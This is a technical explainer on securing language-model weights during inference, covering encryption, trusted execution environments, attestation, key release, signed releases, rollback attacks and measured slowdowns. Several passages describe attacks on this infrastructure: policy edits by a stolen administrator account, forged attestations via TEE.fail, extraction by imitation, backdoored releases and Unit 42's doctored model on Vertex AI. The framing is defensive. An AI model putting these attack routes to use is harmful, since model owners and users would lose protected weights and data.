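An inference server has to decrypt a model before it can answer requests. To produce an answer, it multiplies numbers representing the prompt by the model's weights in layer after layer, and an ordinary processor can only multiply numbers it can read. The weights therefore stay unencrypted in memory for as long as the server runs. Storage encryption doesn't protect them from someone who can read that memory, such as the provider or an attacker who takes over the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer.

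The server can close this gap either by computing directly on the ciphertext or by decrypting the weights inside hardware isolated from the rest of the machine.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, producing an encrypted result. Language models also need operations such as division and exponentials, which the program has to approximate with polynomials. Each multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further computation, and restoring that capacity is slow.

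In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small language model with 8 billion weights on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, which took 366 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Two months later, in *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover a single pass over the prompt, which yields at most one token of the answer. Without encryption, an H100 can read all 16 gigabytes of the model's weights in about five milliseconds, so the same pass should take roughly a hundredth of a second, which makes the encrypted version thousands of times slower.

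Both systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights readable on the server, so even a fast version would not protect the model owner. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude the weights from what they protect. Encrypting the weights too would slow the computation further, because multiplying two ciphertexts takes more work than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number.

### Trusted execution environments

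The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment. On current servers, this is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that never leaves the chip. The hypervisor and the host's operating system can start and stop the virtual machine, but they can read its memory only as ciphertext. The hardware also disables debugging functions that would let the host pause a program and inspect it. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

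Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. The H100 was the first GPU to support this, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré). In confidential mode, the GPU keeps the weights in a region of its memory that hardware firewalls block the host from accessing. The GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly, so the CPU encrypts each transfer and places it in a shared buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU, which lets it compute at almost full speed.

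Some AI accelerators have no such mode. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design for them. Only a small loader, running in its own virtual machine, handles the decrypted weights. The rest of the inference server, which changes often, sends requests to the loader as it would to an accelerator. The loader runs only code that several engineers have reviewed and the company's build server has signed. The design protects the weights from an attacker who takes over the rest of the inference server, but not from the cloud provider, which Anthropic acknowledges it still relies on to secure the hypervisor and the building.

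### Measurement and attestation

A model owner on the other side of the internet can't see whether a server is a genuine trusted execution environment or an ordinary machine imitating one. The hardware therefore measures the software it starts. In a typical design, each stage of the startup process hashes the next stage before running it and adds the hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

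new value = Hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final measurement depends on every component and on their order, so changing one byte of the operating system or the loader produces a different one. The hardware puts this measurement in an attestation document and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A GPU in confidential mode supplies its own signed report. Checking both took two to six seconds in Biderman and colleagues' prototype.

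Attestation identifies the code that is running, but it doesn't show whether that code is safe, and it may not identify the model. In Hu, Wu and colleagues' *SeSeMI* (2024), a research system for running models on untrusted clouds, the measurement covers the code that loads and runs a model but not the model itself. One approved loader can therefore serve many models, but it has to check each model's signature. Otherwise, it would run a substituted model under a valid attestation.

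### How the key reaches the server

The stored model uses envelope encryption, so the loader needs the data key, which the key service can unwrap. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes how to deliver the data key only to an attested loader.

1. An ordinary program on the host copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key into the trusted execution environment.
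2. The loader creates a new key pair and asks the hardware for an attestation document that includes the public key.
3. The loader opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends it the attestation document and the wrapped data key.
4. The key service verifies the hardware's signature and compares the measurement with those of the loaders the owner has approved.
5. If everything matches, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the loader's public key and sends it back.
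6. The loader recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU.

The key service encrypts its answer with the public key inside the attestation document, and the matching private key exists only in the trusted execution environment. The host carries all of this traffic, so it could copy a genuine document and present it as its own, but it couldn't decrypt the answer. Like the connection, the new key pair should use a post-quantum method.

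### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service.

| Location | Main advantage | Who could misuse it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's key service | Easy to set up, often with built-in attestation checks | The provider, and anyone who can edit the key's policy | Trusting the provider |
| A machine the owner controls | Out of the provider's reach | The owner's own key administrators | Building a secure key service and checking attestation correctly |
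| Inside the trusted execution environment | The key never leaves protected memory | Anyone who finds a flaw in the code or hardware | Keeping the key through a restart |

The provider's key service is the most convenient option, but one stolen administrator account can defeat it. Suppose a company keeps its encrypted model in an AWS bucket and the wrapping key in AWS's key service. The key's policy lets only an attested loader unwrap data keys. An attacker who takes over the company's AWS administrator account finds the encrypted weights and sees which key protects them. The attacker then adds a line to the key's policy that lets the stolen account decrypt, downloads the files, has the key service unwrap their data keys, and can read the weights on their own computer.

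This attack does not break any cryptography or tamper with the trusted execution environment. The logs would record the policy change, but the attacker might have the weights before anyone read the logs. Requiring two people to approve policy changes could stop an attacker who has stolen one account, but not the provider.

If the owner runs the key service elsewhere, the same attacker gets only ciphertext, though the attacker can still delete it. To read the model, the attacker now has to break into two separate systems. The risk of policy edits remains, because the owner's key service also has administrators, and an attacker who takes over one of their accounts may be able to make the same edit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the benefit when they write that this arrangement eliminates that risk.

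SeSeMI comes close to the arrangement in the last row of the table. Its key service runs in its own trusted execution environment. The owner attests the key service before giving it the model's key, and the key service attests each new inference server before passing that key on. An access rule specifies a model, a loader's measurement and a user. The key service accepts a new rule only if it arrives encrypted with the owner's long-term key, so a cloud administrator can't add one, but the owner now has to protect that long-term key.

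Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's top two security levels effectively require the key service to run inside the trusted execution environment. Some of these environments have no permanent storage. A key service there can keep its keys in protected memory and run continuously, but if every copy of the service stops at once, the keys are lost and the model can no longer be decrypted.

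The owner of a particularly dangerous model can keep the key service offline, wherever it runs, and connect it only when a server has to start. This works for a few long-running servers, but not for a deployment that starts new ones whenever demand rises.

### Why outsiders must be able to check the loader

The key service identifies an approved loader by its measurement, a hash that doesn't show what the code does. The model owner needs to know what the loader does with the weights after decrypting them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore argue that everyone who depends on the loader must be able to read its source code. The owner can then look for ways the weights might leak, and users can look for ways the loader might log their prompts. Publishing the code has little downside, because the loader should contain no secrets anyway, since anyone with its program file could extract them.

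Reading the loader's source code isn't enough to establish that it is safe, because the server runs a compiled program. Whoever compiles the loader, or an attacker who controls the computer that compiles it, can insert code that isn't in the source. The model owner therefore can't be sure that a loader built by the provider doesn't copy weights, and users can't be sure that one built by the model owner doesn't copy prompts.

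A reproducible build solves this problem. Each party compiles the same source code and should get exactly the same bytes, and therefore the same measurement. The compiler, the tool that packages the program with its libraries, and the tool that turns the package into a bootable image must all produce identical output from identical input. If any of them inserts a timestamp, the measurement can change. If a build isn't reproducible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source code, but this takes more work and gives less certainty.

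Even the build tools need checking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that one set of tools for building such programs downloaded components over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with sufficient network access could have replaced those components.

All of this is easier with a small loader. A normal inference server includes an operating system, a Python interpreter and large machine-learning libraries, which is too much code to review line by line. Running the whole server inside the trusted execution environment is simpler to set up, but a flaw in any of those parts can then expose the weights.

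### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Several companies are turning these ideas into products or open projects, but they don't all protect the same thing.

| System | Status | Protects the weights? | Protects the user's data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview, September 2026 | Yes, from the customer running the model | Not its purpose |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Commercial product | Not its stated purpose | Yes, from Cohere and the cloud provider |
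| Red Hat and Tinfoil's encrypted model images | Exploratory project, October 2025 | Yes | Yes |

The Weight Custody Manifest is for a developer whose model runs on a customer's own machines. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, gives the example of a company that wants an AI agent to search its confidential records without sending them anywhere. The model's developer agrees, but wants only an approved program to be able to read the weights. The manifest contains the developer's conditions for releasing the decryption key. The server asks a key broker for a single-use challenge, which stops anyone from reusing an old attestation. The server's attestation ties that challenge to the running software and a key for the reply. The developer can withdraw access later, although a server that already has the decryption key would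 have to be programmed to stop.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that all 91 cases in the public test suite pass, but they use synthetic attestation evidence and skip the cryptographic checks for GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the server in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public tests are good evidence that the protocol's logic works, but a developer still has to test the hardware that will run the model.

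Cohere, a Canadian AI company, promises the opposite protection, covering customers' prompts and responses rather than its models' weights. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service in which the customer's software checks the server's attestation and then encrypts each prompt so that only the trusted execution environment can read it. Cohere's weights pass through the same protected memory, which should keep them from the cloud provider too. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak customers' data.

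Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with the Tinfoil project to protect both the developer's weights and the user's data. The developer packages the weights as a container image, the standard format for distributing cloud software, and encrypts and signs it. The developer checks the server's attestation before releasing the decryption key, and the user checks it before sending data. Red Hat published this as early work and did not promise a supported product.

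### What confidential inference costs

In published measurements, confidential mode reduces a server's throughput by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. Much of this variation comes from the software and the workload. The table lists results from three sources, and "patched" means the testers had adapted the serving software to confidential mode.

| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Slowdown |
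|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, AMD processor | 3 billion weights, batches of 4–16 | 28.5% |
| | | 8 billion weights, batches of 4–16 | 4.6% |
| | | 32 billion weights, average over batches of 1–128 | 0.3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel processor | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 simultaneous requests, unpatched | 34–39% |
| | One B200, Intel processor | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 simultaneous requests, patched | Under 1% |
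| | Four B200s, Intel processors | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 simultaneous requests, patched | 1.5% |
| | Eight B200s, Intel processors | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 simultaneous requests, patched | 2.8–3.6% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, Intel processors | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| | | Gemma-4-31B, 128 simultaneous requests | 14.2% |
| | | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 27.6% |

Asad and Grunseid, who wrote *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai. Yin and Wang, who wrote *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), work for Phala, which develops similar technology. Both companies would benefit from reporting small slowdowns, but both papers also report large ones. In Yin and Wang's tests, for example, confidential mode slowed the model GLM-4.7-Flash by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, depending on the number of simultaneous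 requests.

The delay in confidential mode comes from data transfers between the processor and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that an earlier study of H100 GPUs also identified these transfers as an important cause. The sources agree that the GPU's calculations are not the problem. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplies matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode.

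For each token, the processor sends the GPU many small commands. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra delay per command in confidential mode. A model with 9 billion weights needed about 185 commands per step, which adds 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. A larger model spends longer calculating between commands, so the same delay matters less. The software can record a sequence of commands and start it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the time per step from 2.41 to 1.04 times normal.

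Serving programs normally save time by copying one step's results while preparing the next. Confidential mode forces many of these copies to wait for each other, so the usual setting can make the server slower. For one model with 27 billion weights, Yin and Wang changed a single setting and reduced the slowdown from 21% to 9%, compared with an ordinary server at its best setting. They reported a slowdown of about 1%, but that compares the confidential server with an ordinary one using the same changed setting, which slows an ordinary server. The 9% figure is more relevant to an owner deciding whether to use confidential mode.

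Models that are too large for one GPU slow down further because the GPUs must encrypt the data they exchange. Asad and Grunseid found that this reduces the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18%. The effect on users depends on how much the GPUs communicate. When MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, ran on eight GPUs with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the slowdown was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens. For answers of 2,048 tokens, it was about 1% in one test, 4.8% in another, and 3.6% as the median of five runs, so differences of a few percentage points in these results mean little.

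The loss also depends on how the operator divides the model among the GPUs. When GPUs shared each attention calculation, which relates the tokens in a text to one another, the loss grew from 9% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. In a different model, where each GPU did that calculation alone, the loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range.

Loading a model can become much slower, but better software removes most of the delay. GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, took 287 seconds to load on a confidential B300 with the standard loader. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels in parallel and preparing them in advance. At the same rates, the 140-gigabyte example model would take over ten minutes with the standard loader and less than 20 seconds with the improved one.

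Using several GPUs also leaves a gap in the attestation. On the B300 system that Yin and Wang tested, software on the host configures the switches that connect the GPUs. A customer can verify the virtual machine and each GPU, but not that software or the routes it sets up. The operator of a large confidential model therefore still has to trust part of the host.

### Side channels and physical attacks

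A side channel leaks information through a computer's physical behaviour, such as its timing, power use or radio emissions. A timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data. *Kraken* (2026) reports that radio emissions from a consumer GPU running a language model leak information even at a distance. The work was a proof of concept, and extracting billions of weights this way would be hard. But a company that adapts a public model often changes only a small set of weights, and a thief would need to extract only those.

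Physical attacks on server memory are a more immediate problem. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that observes traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the secret key that an up-to-date Intel machine uses for attestation. They could then run GPU programs without any protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation check. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail came weeks after two other attacks.

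An attacker who has such a key can sign an attestation document that names an approved loader, and send it from an ordinary computer. If the key service checks nothing else, it will send the data key to a machine whose memory the attacker can read. The stolen key can come from any trusted Intel machine of the right type, including one that doesn't belong to the provider hosting the model. Pogorelec points out that the Weight Custody Manifest has the same limit, since a valid signature doesn't show whether someone has stolen the signing key.

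Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope because they designed the technology for data centres whose operators control physical access. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel can't fix the memory encryption through a processor update, and AMD plans no firmware update. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a key service should accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. The service can also require a valid workload identity, so a forged attestation is not enough by itself.

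A trusted execution environment, combined with a list of accepted processors, is still worthwhile for a model owner who rents servers from a large cloud company. The owner mainly has to trust the hardware's manufacturers and the people who can physically reach the machines, rather than everyone who can administer the host. A developer who ships weights to a customer's own data centre gets less protection, because the customer is the potential thief and has physical access to the machine.

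### Flaws in the loader

An attested loader can still have a bug in the code that interprets files and network messages. These may come from an attacker who controls the host, and that attacker could use the bug to run commands inside the trusted execution environment. The attestation would not change, because the hardware measured the code when the loader started.

After the bug is fixed, the owner must remove the old loader's measurement from the key service's list as soon as the new loader is running. Otherwise, an attacker can start the old, vulnerable version, obtain a valid attestation for it and receive the data key. The key service must also reject loaders running in debug mode, which lets the host inspect memory that the hardware would otherwise protect.

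### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect hardware doesn't stop someone from learning about a model by using it. How much they can learn depends on what they see. Suppose a layer multiplies an input of d numbers by a matrix of weights, G. An attacker who sees the exact inputs and outputs for d independent inputs can write them as two matrices, X and Y, and solve for the weights:

Y = XG, so G = X⁻¹Y

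A system that shares intermediate results with users can expose the model's weights. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe Talaria, which protects prompts by splitting each calculation between a user's confidential virtual machine and a cloud GPU that holds the weights. They argue that the user can't recover the weights from a table prepared in advance, because it contains fewer than the d rows needed. But the program in the virtual machine also handles the exact input and output of each multiplication by the weights, for every token, so after enough tokens it would have d rows. The weights are therefore safe only if attestation ensures that the user runs the approved program, which doesn't save or analyse those results.

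A public chat service normally shows only the final text, so an attacker can't solve for the weights as directly, but they can collect many answers and train another model to imitate them. The copy has different weights and is usually less capable, but it may be good enough to compete with the original or reproduce a dangerous skill.

An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system, does little against imitation. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each are about four gigabytes of text, while the example model's weights are 140 gigabytes, and the attacker can spread the requests over months and many accounts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include protection against this kind of extraction among the model owner's requirements, but a trusted execution environment doesn't provide it. The owner has to limit requests at the public interface, look for accounts that appear to be collecting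 training data, and avoid returning more detail than users need, such as the probability of every possible next token.

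## How do encryption, signing and access rules work together in one deployment?

Someone can replace an encrypted model or copy a signed one, so a deployment needs both encryption and signing, along with rules on who may use the files and the keys. Lockbox, a system by Microsoft employees, combines encryption and access rules for confidential documents. Its design is a useful starting point, although it has no signatures and its documents are far smaller than a model.

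### Lockbox

*Lockbox* (Thotempudi, Batta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for red-team reports, which explain step by step how a company's own testers broke into its systems. The testers upload the reports, and the company's defenders use an AI service to check them for attacks that existing alarms would miss.

1. A tester signs in through Microsoft's identity service, and Lockbox checks that the tester's role allows uploads.
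2. A key service, vault A, creates an RSA key pair. The private key can't leave the vault, and the server passes the public key to the tester's browser.
3. The browser generates a 256-bit AES key, encrypts the report with it, and wraps the AES key with the RSA public key.
4. The server puts the encrypted report in cloud storage and the wrapped AES key in a second vault, B.
5. When an authorised defender requests an analysis, the server fetches the wrapped key from vault B and has vault A unwrap it.
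6. The server decrypts the report in memory, sends the text to the AI service and stores the results. It then clears the report and the key from memory.

The storage service typically deletes encrypted reports after seven days, and vault A's log records who unwrapped each key and when. Someone who copies the storage gets only ciphertext. The second vault also prevents someone who can write only to storage from swapping the wrapped key, a vulnerability AWS had to fix in its encryption libraries. But the server's identity can use the storage and both vaults, so an attacker who takes over the server can decrypt every stored report.

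In Thotempudi and colleagues' description, text is readable in the browser, the server's memory and the AI service, which receives the whole report, although they say it is readable only in the first two. The results, which may also contain sensitive findings, are stored under the provider's default encryption. Microsoft's cloud runs the server, the vaults and the AI service, so Lockbox doesn't protect the reports from the provider.

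The paper mentions an internal security review but includes no speed measurements or attack tests, and it leaves key rotation to future work. It is also inconsistent on whether Lockbox creates an RSA key pair for each upload or a single pair at startup. With a single pair, destroying one key would make every report unreadable.

Applying Lockbox's design to a 140-gigabyte model requires several changes. A release pipeline has to encrypt the model in pieces, because a browser can't reasonably handle a file that large. Inference servers start without a person signing in, so workload identity and attestation replace the login. An inference server also holds decrypted weights for weeks, whereas Lockbox holds a decrypted report only during an analysis. Clearing memory promptly therefore achieves little, and the server needs a trusted execution environment. The company has to keep the encrypted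 model for months or years, so it can't put off key rotation.

The missing signature also matters more for a model than for a document. Anyone with Lockbox's public key can wrap a new AES key, so a person who could write to both storage and vault B could substitute a different document. Nobody can spot a doctored model by looking at its weights, though a defender might notice a strange report.

### Releasing version 8

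Suppose a company serves version 7 of its customer-service model and wants to replace it with version 8, which has 70 billion weights in 140 gigabytes of files. The company stores the encrypted files with a cloud provider, runs the key service on its own hardware, and rents trusted execution environments for its inference servers.

1. Sign. The signer opens the trainer's candidate on its own machine and scans it. It then signs a manifest containing the hash of every file, the model's name, the version number and the word "production".
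2. Encrypt. The signer encrypts the files and the signed manifest under new data keys, which the key service wraps. The trainer had already encrypted the candidate, but encrypting it again rules out a ciphertext that a compromised trainer built to open differently under a second key.
3. Upload. The signer uploads the ciphertext and the wrapped keys to a staging bucket, with a second signature that covers the ciphertext.
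4. Approve. Two people approve a policy that lets the production loader unwrap the keys for version 8. The policy includes the hash of the signed manifest. The registry checks the second signature, copies the files to the production bucket and lists the new version.
5. Release the key. A new inference server sends the wrapped keys to the key service, with its workload identity and attestation. If both satisfy the policy, the key service returns the data keys and the approved manifest hash, encrypted for that server alone.
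6. Decrypt. The loader decrypts the files piece by piece in protected memory and rejects any piece with a wrong authentication tag.
7. Verify. The loader compares the manifest with the approved hash, checks its signature, and hashes each file during decryption.
8. Load. The loader passes the bytes it has checked to the inference engine. The server accepts requests only after the last hash matches.

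The signer here also uploads the release, so it needs wider permissions than one that only writes signature files. In exchange, no program between the signer and the inference server handles unencrypted weights.

### Why the first signature covers the readable files

Anderson and Needham, in *Robustness principles for public key protocols*, advise designers to sign before encrypting, because a signature on ciphertext doesn't show that the signer knew what was inside. They also describe an attack on systems that encrypt first. Suppose Alice encrypts a message M with Bob's RSA public key, which consists of an exponent e and a modulus n, and then signs the result. Bob knows the factors of n. If they are small enough, he can choose a different message, M′, and find a number x such that:

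(M′)^x = M (mod n), and therefore (M′)^(xe) = M^e (mod n)

Bob then registers a new public key with the exponent xe. The ciphertext that Alice signed is now a valid encryption of M′, which she never wrote.

This attack doesn't work on weights encrypted with AES, but the AWS libraries lacked key commitment, which created a similar weakness. If an attacker had swapped the wrapped key, a signature over the ciphertext would still have been valid, but a signature over the unencrypted files would have exposed the change.

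Connect2id's *Nested signed and encrypted JSON Web Token (JWT)*, a guide to signing and encrypting small login tokens, gives two further reasons to sign before encrypting. An attacker can't strip off an encrypted signature, and outsiders can't see who signed. For a private model, encrypting the manifest also hides the hashes that a buyer could use to confirm that stolen weights are genuine.

Signing before encrypting also has a weakness. *Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS, PEM, PGP, and XML* (Davis, 2001) shows that a recipient can decrypt a signed message, encrypt it for someone else and forward it with the signature intact. The new recipient then wrongly believes that the author sent it to them. An insider with the data keys could similarly present a signed test model as a production release. Davis's simplest repair is to name the intended recipient in the signed text, which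 is why the manifest for version 8 includes the word "production". If the company licensed the model to a customer, the manifest would name that customer.

Davis also describes a repair in which the sender signs again after encrypting. Connect2id considers a second signature unnecessary for its tokens because authenticated encryption already detects changes. That is a good argument when every system that checks the file has the data key. The registry doesn't have the key, so it can't check an authentication tag and needs the second signature to reject a damaged or unauthorised file before it reaches production. A company can leave out the second signature if its inference servers do all the checking.

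### An old version served again

Suppose version 6 of a model has a known flaw. Its signature is still valid, so an attacker who controls the storage could put the version 6 files where servers expect version 8.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested attacks of this kind on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The device received signed packs of documents, not weights, for a local AI assistant to search. When it checked only signatures and hashes, it rejected three of nine bad updates. The six it accepted included an older pack, an expired one and one signed with a revoked key. When it also checked each pack's sequence number, expiry date, signing key and compatibility, it rejected all nine. Verifying a valid pack still took about 4.5 milliseconds.

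A sequence number works on such a device because the device keeps a record of the last pack it installed. A new cloud server has no such record, and even if it kept one, an attacker who controls its disk could restore an older version. Isolated hardware doesn't solve this by itself. *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) points out that Intel's SGX enclaves, an earlier kind of trusted execution environment, can encrypt data for storage on the host but can't verify that the host later returns the latest copy.

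Chiron, a system for training and using models on an untrusted cloud, gives the user a hash of the finished model. The user attaches this expected hash to every query, and the enclave answers only if that hash matches the model it has loaded. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a similar check for a model trained on computers around the world. Each machine that generates training examples compares the hash of its downloaded checkpoint with one from the training machines and discards the file if they differ. Both checks protect the model only if an attacker can't alter the expected hash on its way to the checker.

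When a server starts, the key service supplies the expected hash for version 8. The company's gateway, which receives users' requests, can also attach the hash to each request, since users won't do so themselves. Checking the hash on each request catches a server that started last month and is still running version 7 after the company has withdrawn that version.

*TensorFlow-Serving* (2017), about Google's software for serving models, describes operators deliberately returning to an old version when a new one is faulty, and running two versions side by side to compare them. A rule that accepts only rising version numbers would block both. With expected hashes, two people can approve version 7 again, or approve both versions for a trial.

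An attacker can also replay old access rules. *An End-to-End Encryption Solution for Enterprise Content Applications* (2020) gives the example of Alice, who has lost permission to write to a file but regains it by restoring an older copy of the file's header, whose signature is still valid. To prevent this, the paper proposes a hash tree over all the headers, with a root that the owner regularly timestamps and signs. CryptoTensors, the encrypted model format by Zhu and colleagues, appears open to a similar replay because it stores access rules in a signed header. The version 8 deployment avoids the problem by keeping the current rules in the key service.

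### A file changed between check and load

Some loaders verify a file on disk and then give its location to the inference engine, which opens the file again. Someone who controls the disk can swap the file in between, and even a good signature check won't catch the swap. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models' memory components, describes a checker that correctly identified all six tensors the attack had altered in a full production model, but that can't detect changes made after verification.

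The remedy is to load the same bytes the program checked. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a service that does this while combining a public model with a private adapter, a small set of additional weights. The loader reads the files into protected memory, verifies them there and passes those bytes directly to the inference engine. It never writes the decrypted adapter to disk.

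Li and colleagues tested models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights. With each model, the service rejected packages that had a wrong identifier, hash, key or size, but the team did not attempt a live swap. On the larger of their two test machines, the service added about a quarter of a second per request, and its answers matched those of an unprotected program on the same machine token for token.

They also looked for a failure that hashing can't detect, in which the engine loads a genuine adapter but multiplies its contribution by zero. The model then behaves as if the adapter weren't there. A few test prompts with known answers can catch this before a server starts taking requests.

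A similar gap exists between the CPU, which usually verifies the weights, and the GPU, which uses them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes closing it by hashing the weights on the GPU itself, as the Sentry system does. The method runs on current hardware, but the version with hardware attestation depends on a future Intel feature. Until then, encrypted transfers to a GPU in confidential mode should stop the host from altering the weights in transit.

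### Readable copies in caches and backups

A readable copy on disk can undo all of this encryption. An inference engine might save converted weights to start faster next time. The operating system might write part of its memory to disk when memory runs short or a program crashes. A nightly backup could then copy those files to a system that many more people can read.

Li and colleagues disabled both of these routes from memory to disk, along with debugging tools that can read another program's memory. The company should do the same on its inference servers and on the signer's machine, which also handles the whole model in readable form. It can still cache version 8 on a server's disk as ciphertext. After a restart, the server then avoids the 37-minute download but still needs the key service's permission to decrypt the model. To find any readable copies that were saved anyway, the company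 can search its disks and backups for a few distinctive stretches of the unencrypted weights.

### When the key service is down

If the key service goes down, running inference servers keep working but new ones can't start, as in an identity-server outage. Any server that crashes during the outage stays down, and if demand rises, users have to wait or the service has to turn them away.

A strict policy can have the same effect even when the key service is working normally. In the tests by Li and colleagues, an automatic update changed three entries in a machine's boot log, and the verifier did not release the adapter's key because nobody had approved the new boot sequence, even though the hardware's security status was up to date. The company should turn off automatic updates on its inference servers and approve each new measurement before installing the update. It should keep accepting the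 old measurement until every server has changed over, unless the update fixes a security flaw that an attacker could use in the meantime.

For real outages, the company can run copies of the key service in several locations and keep some spare inference servers running. New servers can download the ciphertext during the outage and wait for the key. If a rule allows unwrapping only in the first hour after a server starts, a server that waits longer will be refused its key even after the service recovers. The simplest solution is to restart the loader and keep the downloaded ciphertext.

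The company could also let servers keep data keys in protected memory, so that a restarted loader doesn't need the key service. But a server could then reload a withdrawn model until its stored key expired. For a valuable model, spare servers are the better choice, even though they cost more. A server should never load an unencrypted copy during an outage, since an attacker could then cause an outage to make it do so.

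### Rotation and revocation

The company may want to replace the wrapping key on a schedule or move to a new algorithm. Rewrapping the data keys takes very little work because the encrypted weights stay as they are. But in the format by Zhu and colleagues, the wrapped keys are in the signed header, so every rewrapping needs a new signature. In Version 8, they are outside the signed manifest, so the key administrator can rotate the wrapping key without involving the signer.

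Rewrapping doesn't help if a data key has leaked, because it leaves the data key unchanged. The company then has to decrypt all 140 gigabytes, encrypt them under new keys, upload the result and delete the old ciphertext. At 37 minutes in each direction, the transfers alone would take more than an hour. The first signature remains valid because the readable files haven't changed, but the signer has to replace the second one. Anyone who already has the old ciphertext and the leaked key can still read version 8.

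To revoke an inference server's access, the company removes the server from the policies so that it can't get more keys, then shuts it down because the weights are still in its memory. Revoking a signing key means removing it from every server's list of trusted keys. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested a pack that was signed with a revoked key but whose manifest named the current one. The simpler verifier accepted the pack because it tried every key it had ever trusted, while the stricter one rejected it because it tried only the key named in the manifest.

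Changing the keys does not protect weights that a thief already has in readable form. The company can replace the model, but *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) considers an attacker who uses the stolen model to find inputs that fool it, then tries them on the replacement. Some may still work, so the company should test the new model against inputs that fool the old one before releasing it.

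### What one compromise yields

The table shows what an attacker gains by taking over one part of the version 8 deployment, assuming that two-person approval works and the hardware has no exploitable flaw.

| Compromised part | What the attacker gains | What remains protected |
|---|---|---|
| Storage account | Ciphertext of every stored version, and the power to delete or withhold files | Readable weights. Servers refuse replaced or outdated files |
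| Signing identity, from a stolen credential | Valid signatures on doctored models | Production servers, which accept only an approved manifest hash |
| Signing identity, including the signer's machine | Readable candidates, and a chance to submit a backdoored release that the approvers can't distinguish from a good one | Stored production versions and access policies |
| Registry | Model names, versions and file locations, and the power to stop new servers by sending them to the wrong files | Readable weights. Servers still refuse unapproved versions |
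| Key administrator | The power to disable or destroy keys, which stops new servers and could make the stored model permanently unreadable | Readable weights, which would also require a second approver and access to the files |
| Inference server, including its protected memory | Readable weights of version 8, users' prompts and control over the answers | Stored files, other versions and the signing key |

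## What have attacks on cloud model platforms shown?

Most of the detailed evidence about attacks on cloud model platforms comes from researchers who attack their own test accounts. Real intrusions have also happened, but victims usually publish less about how the attackers got in and what they took. The most extensive public work comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which has repeatedly examined Vertex AI, Google's platform for training, storing and running models.

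On Vertex AI, a customer's models run in a tenant project, which Google owns and manages. Programs there run under service accounts that Google sets up. A customer can therefore write careful policies for its own people and programs but overlook the account used to read its models' weights.

### A deployed model that could read the others

Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, from November 2024, describes two flaws in Vertex AI. To demonstrate the more serious one, the researchers deployed a doctored model in their own test project. When the model started, it gave them control of the environment it ran in, which used a service account named custom-online-prediction. This account's permissions were read-only but covered the files of every model deployed in the project.

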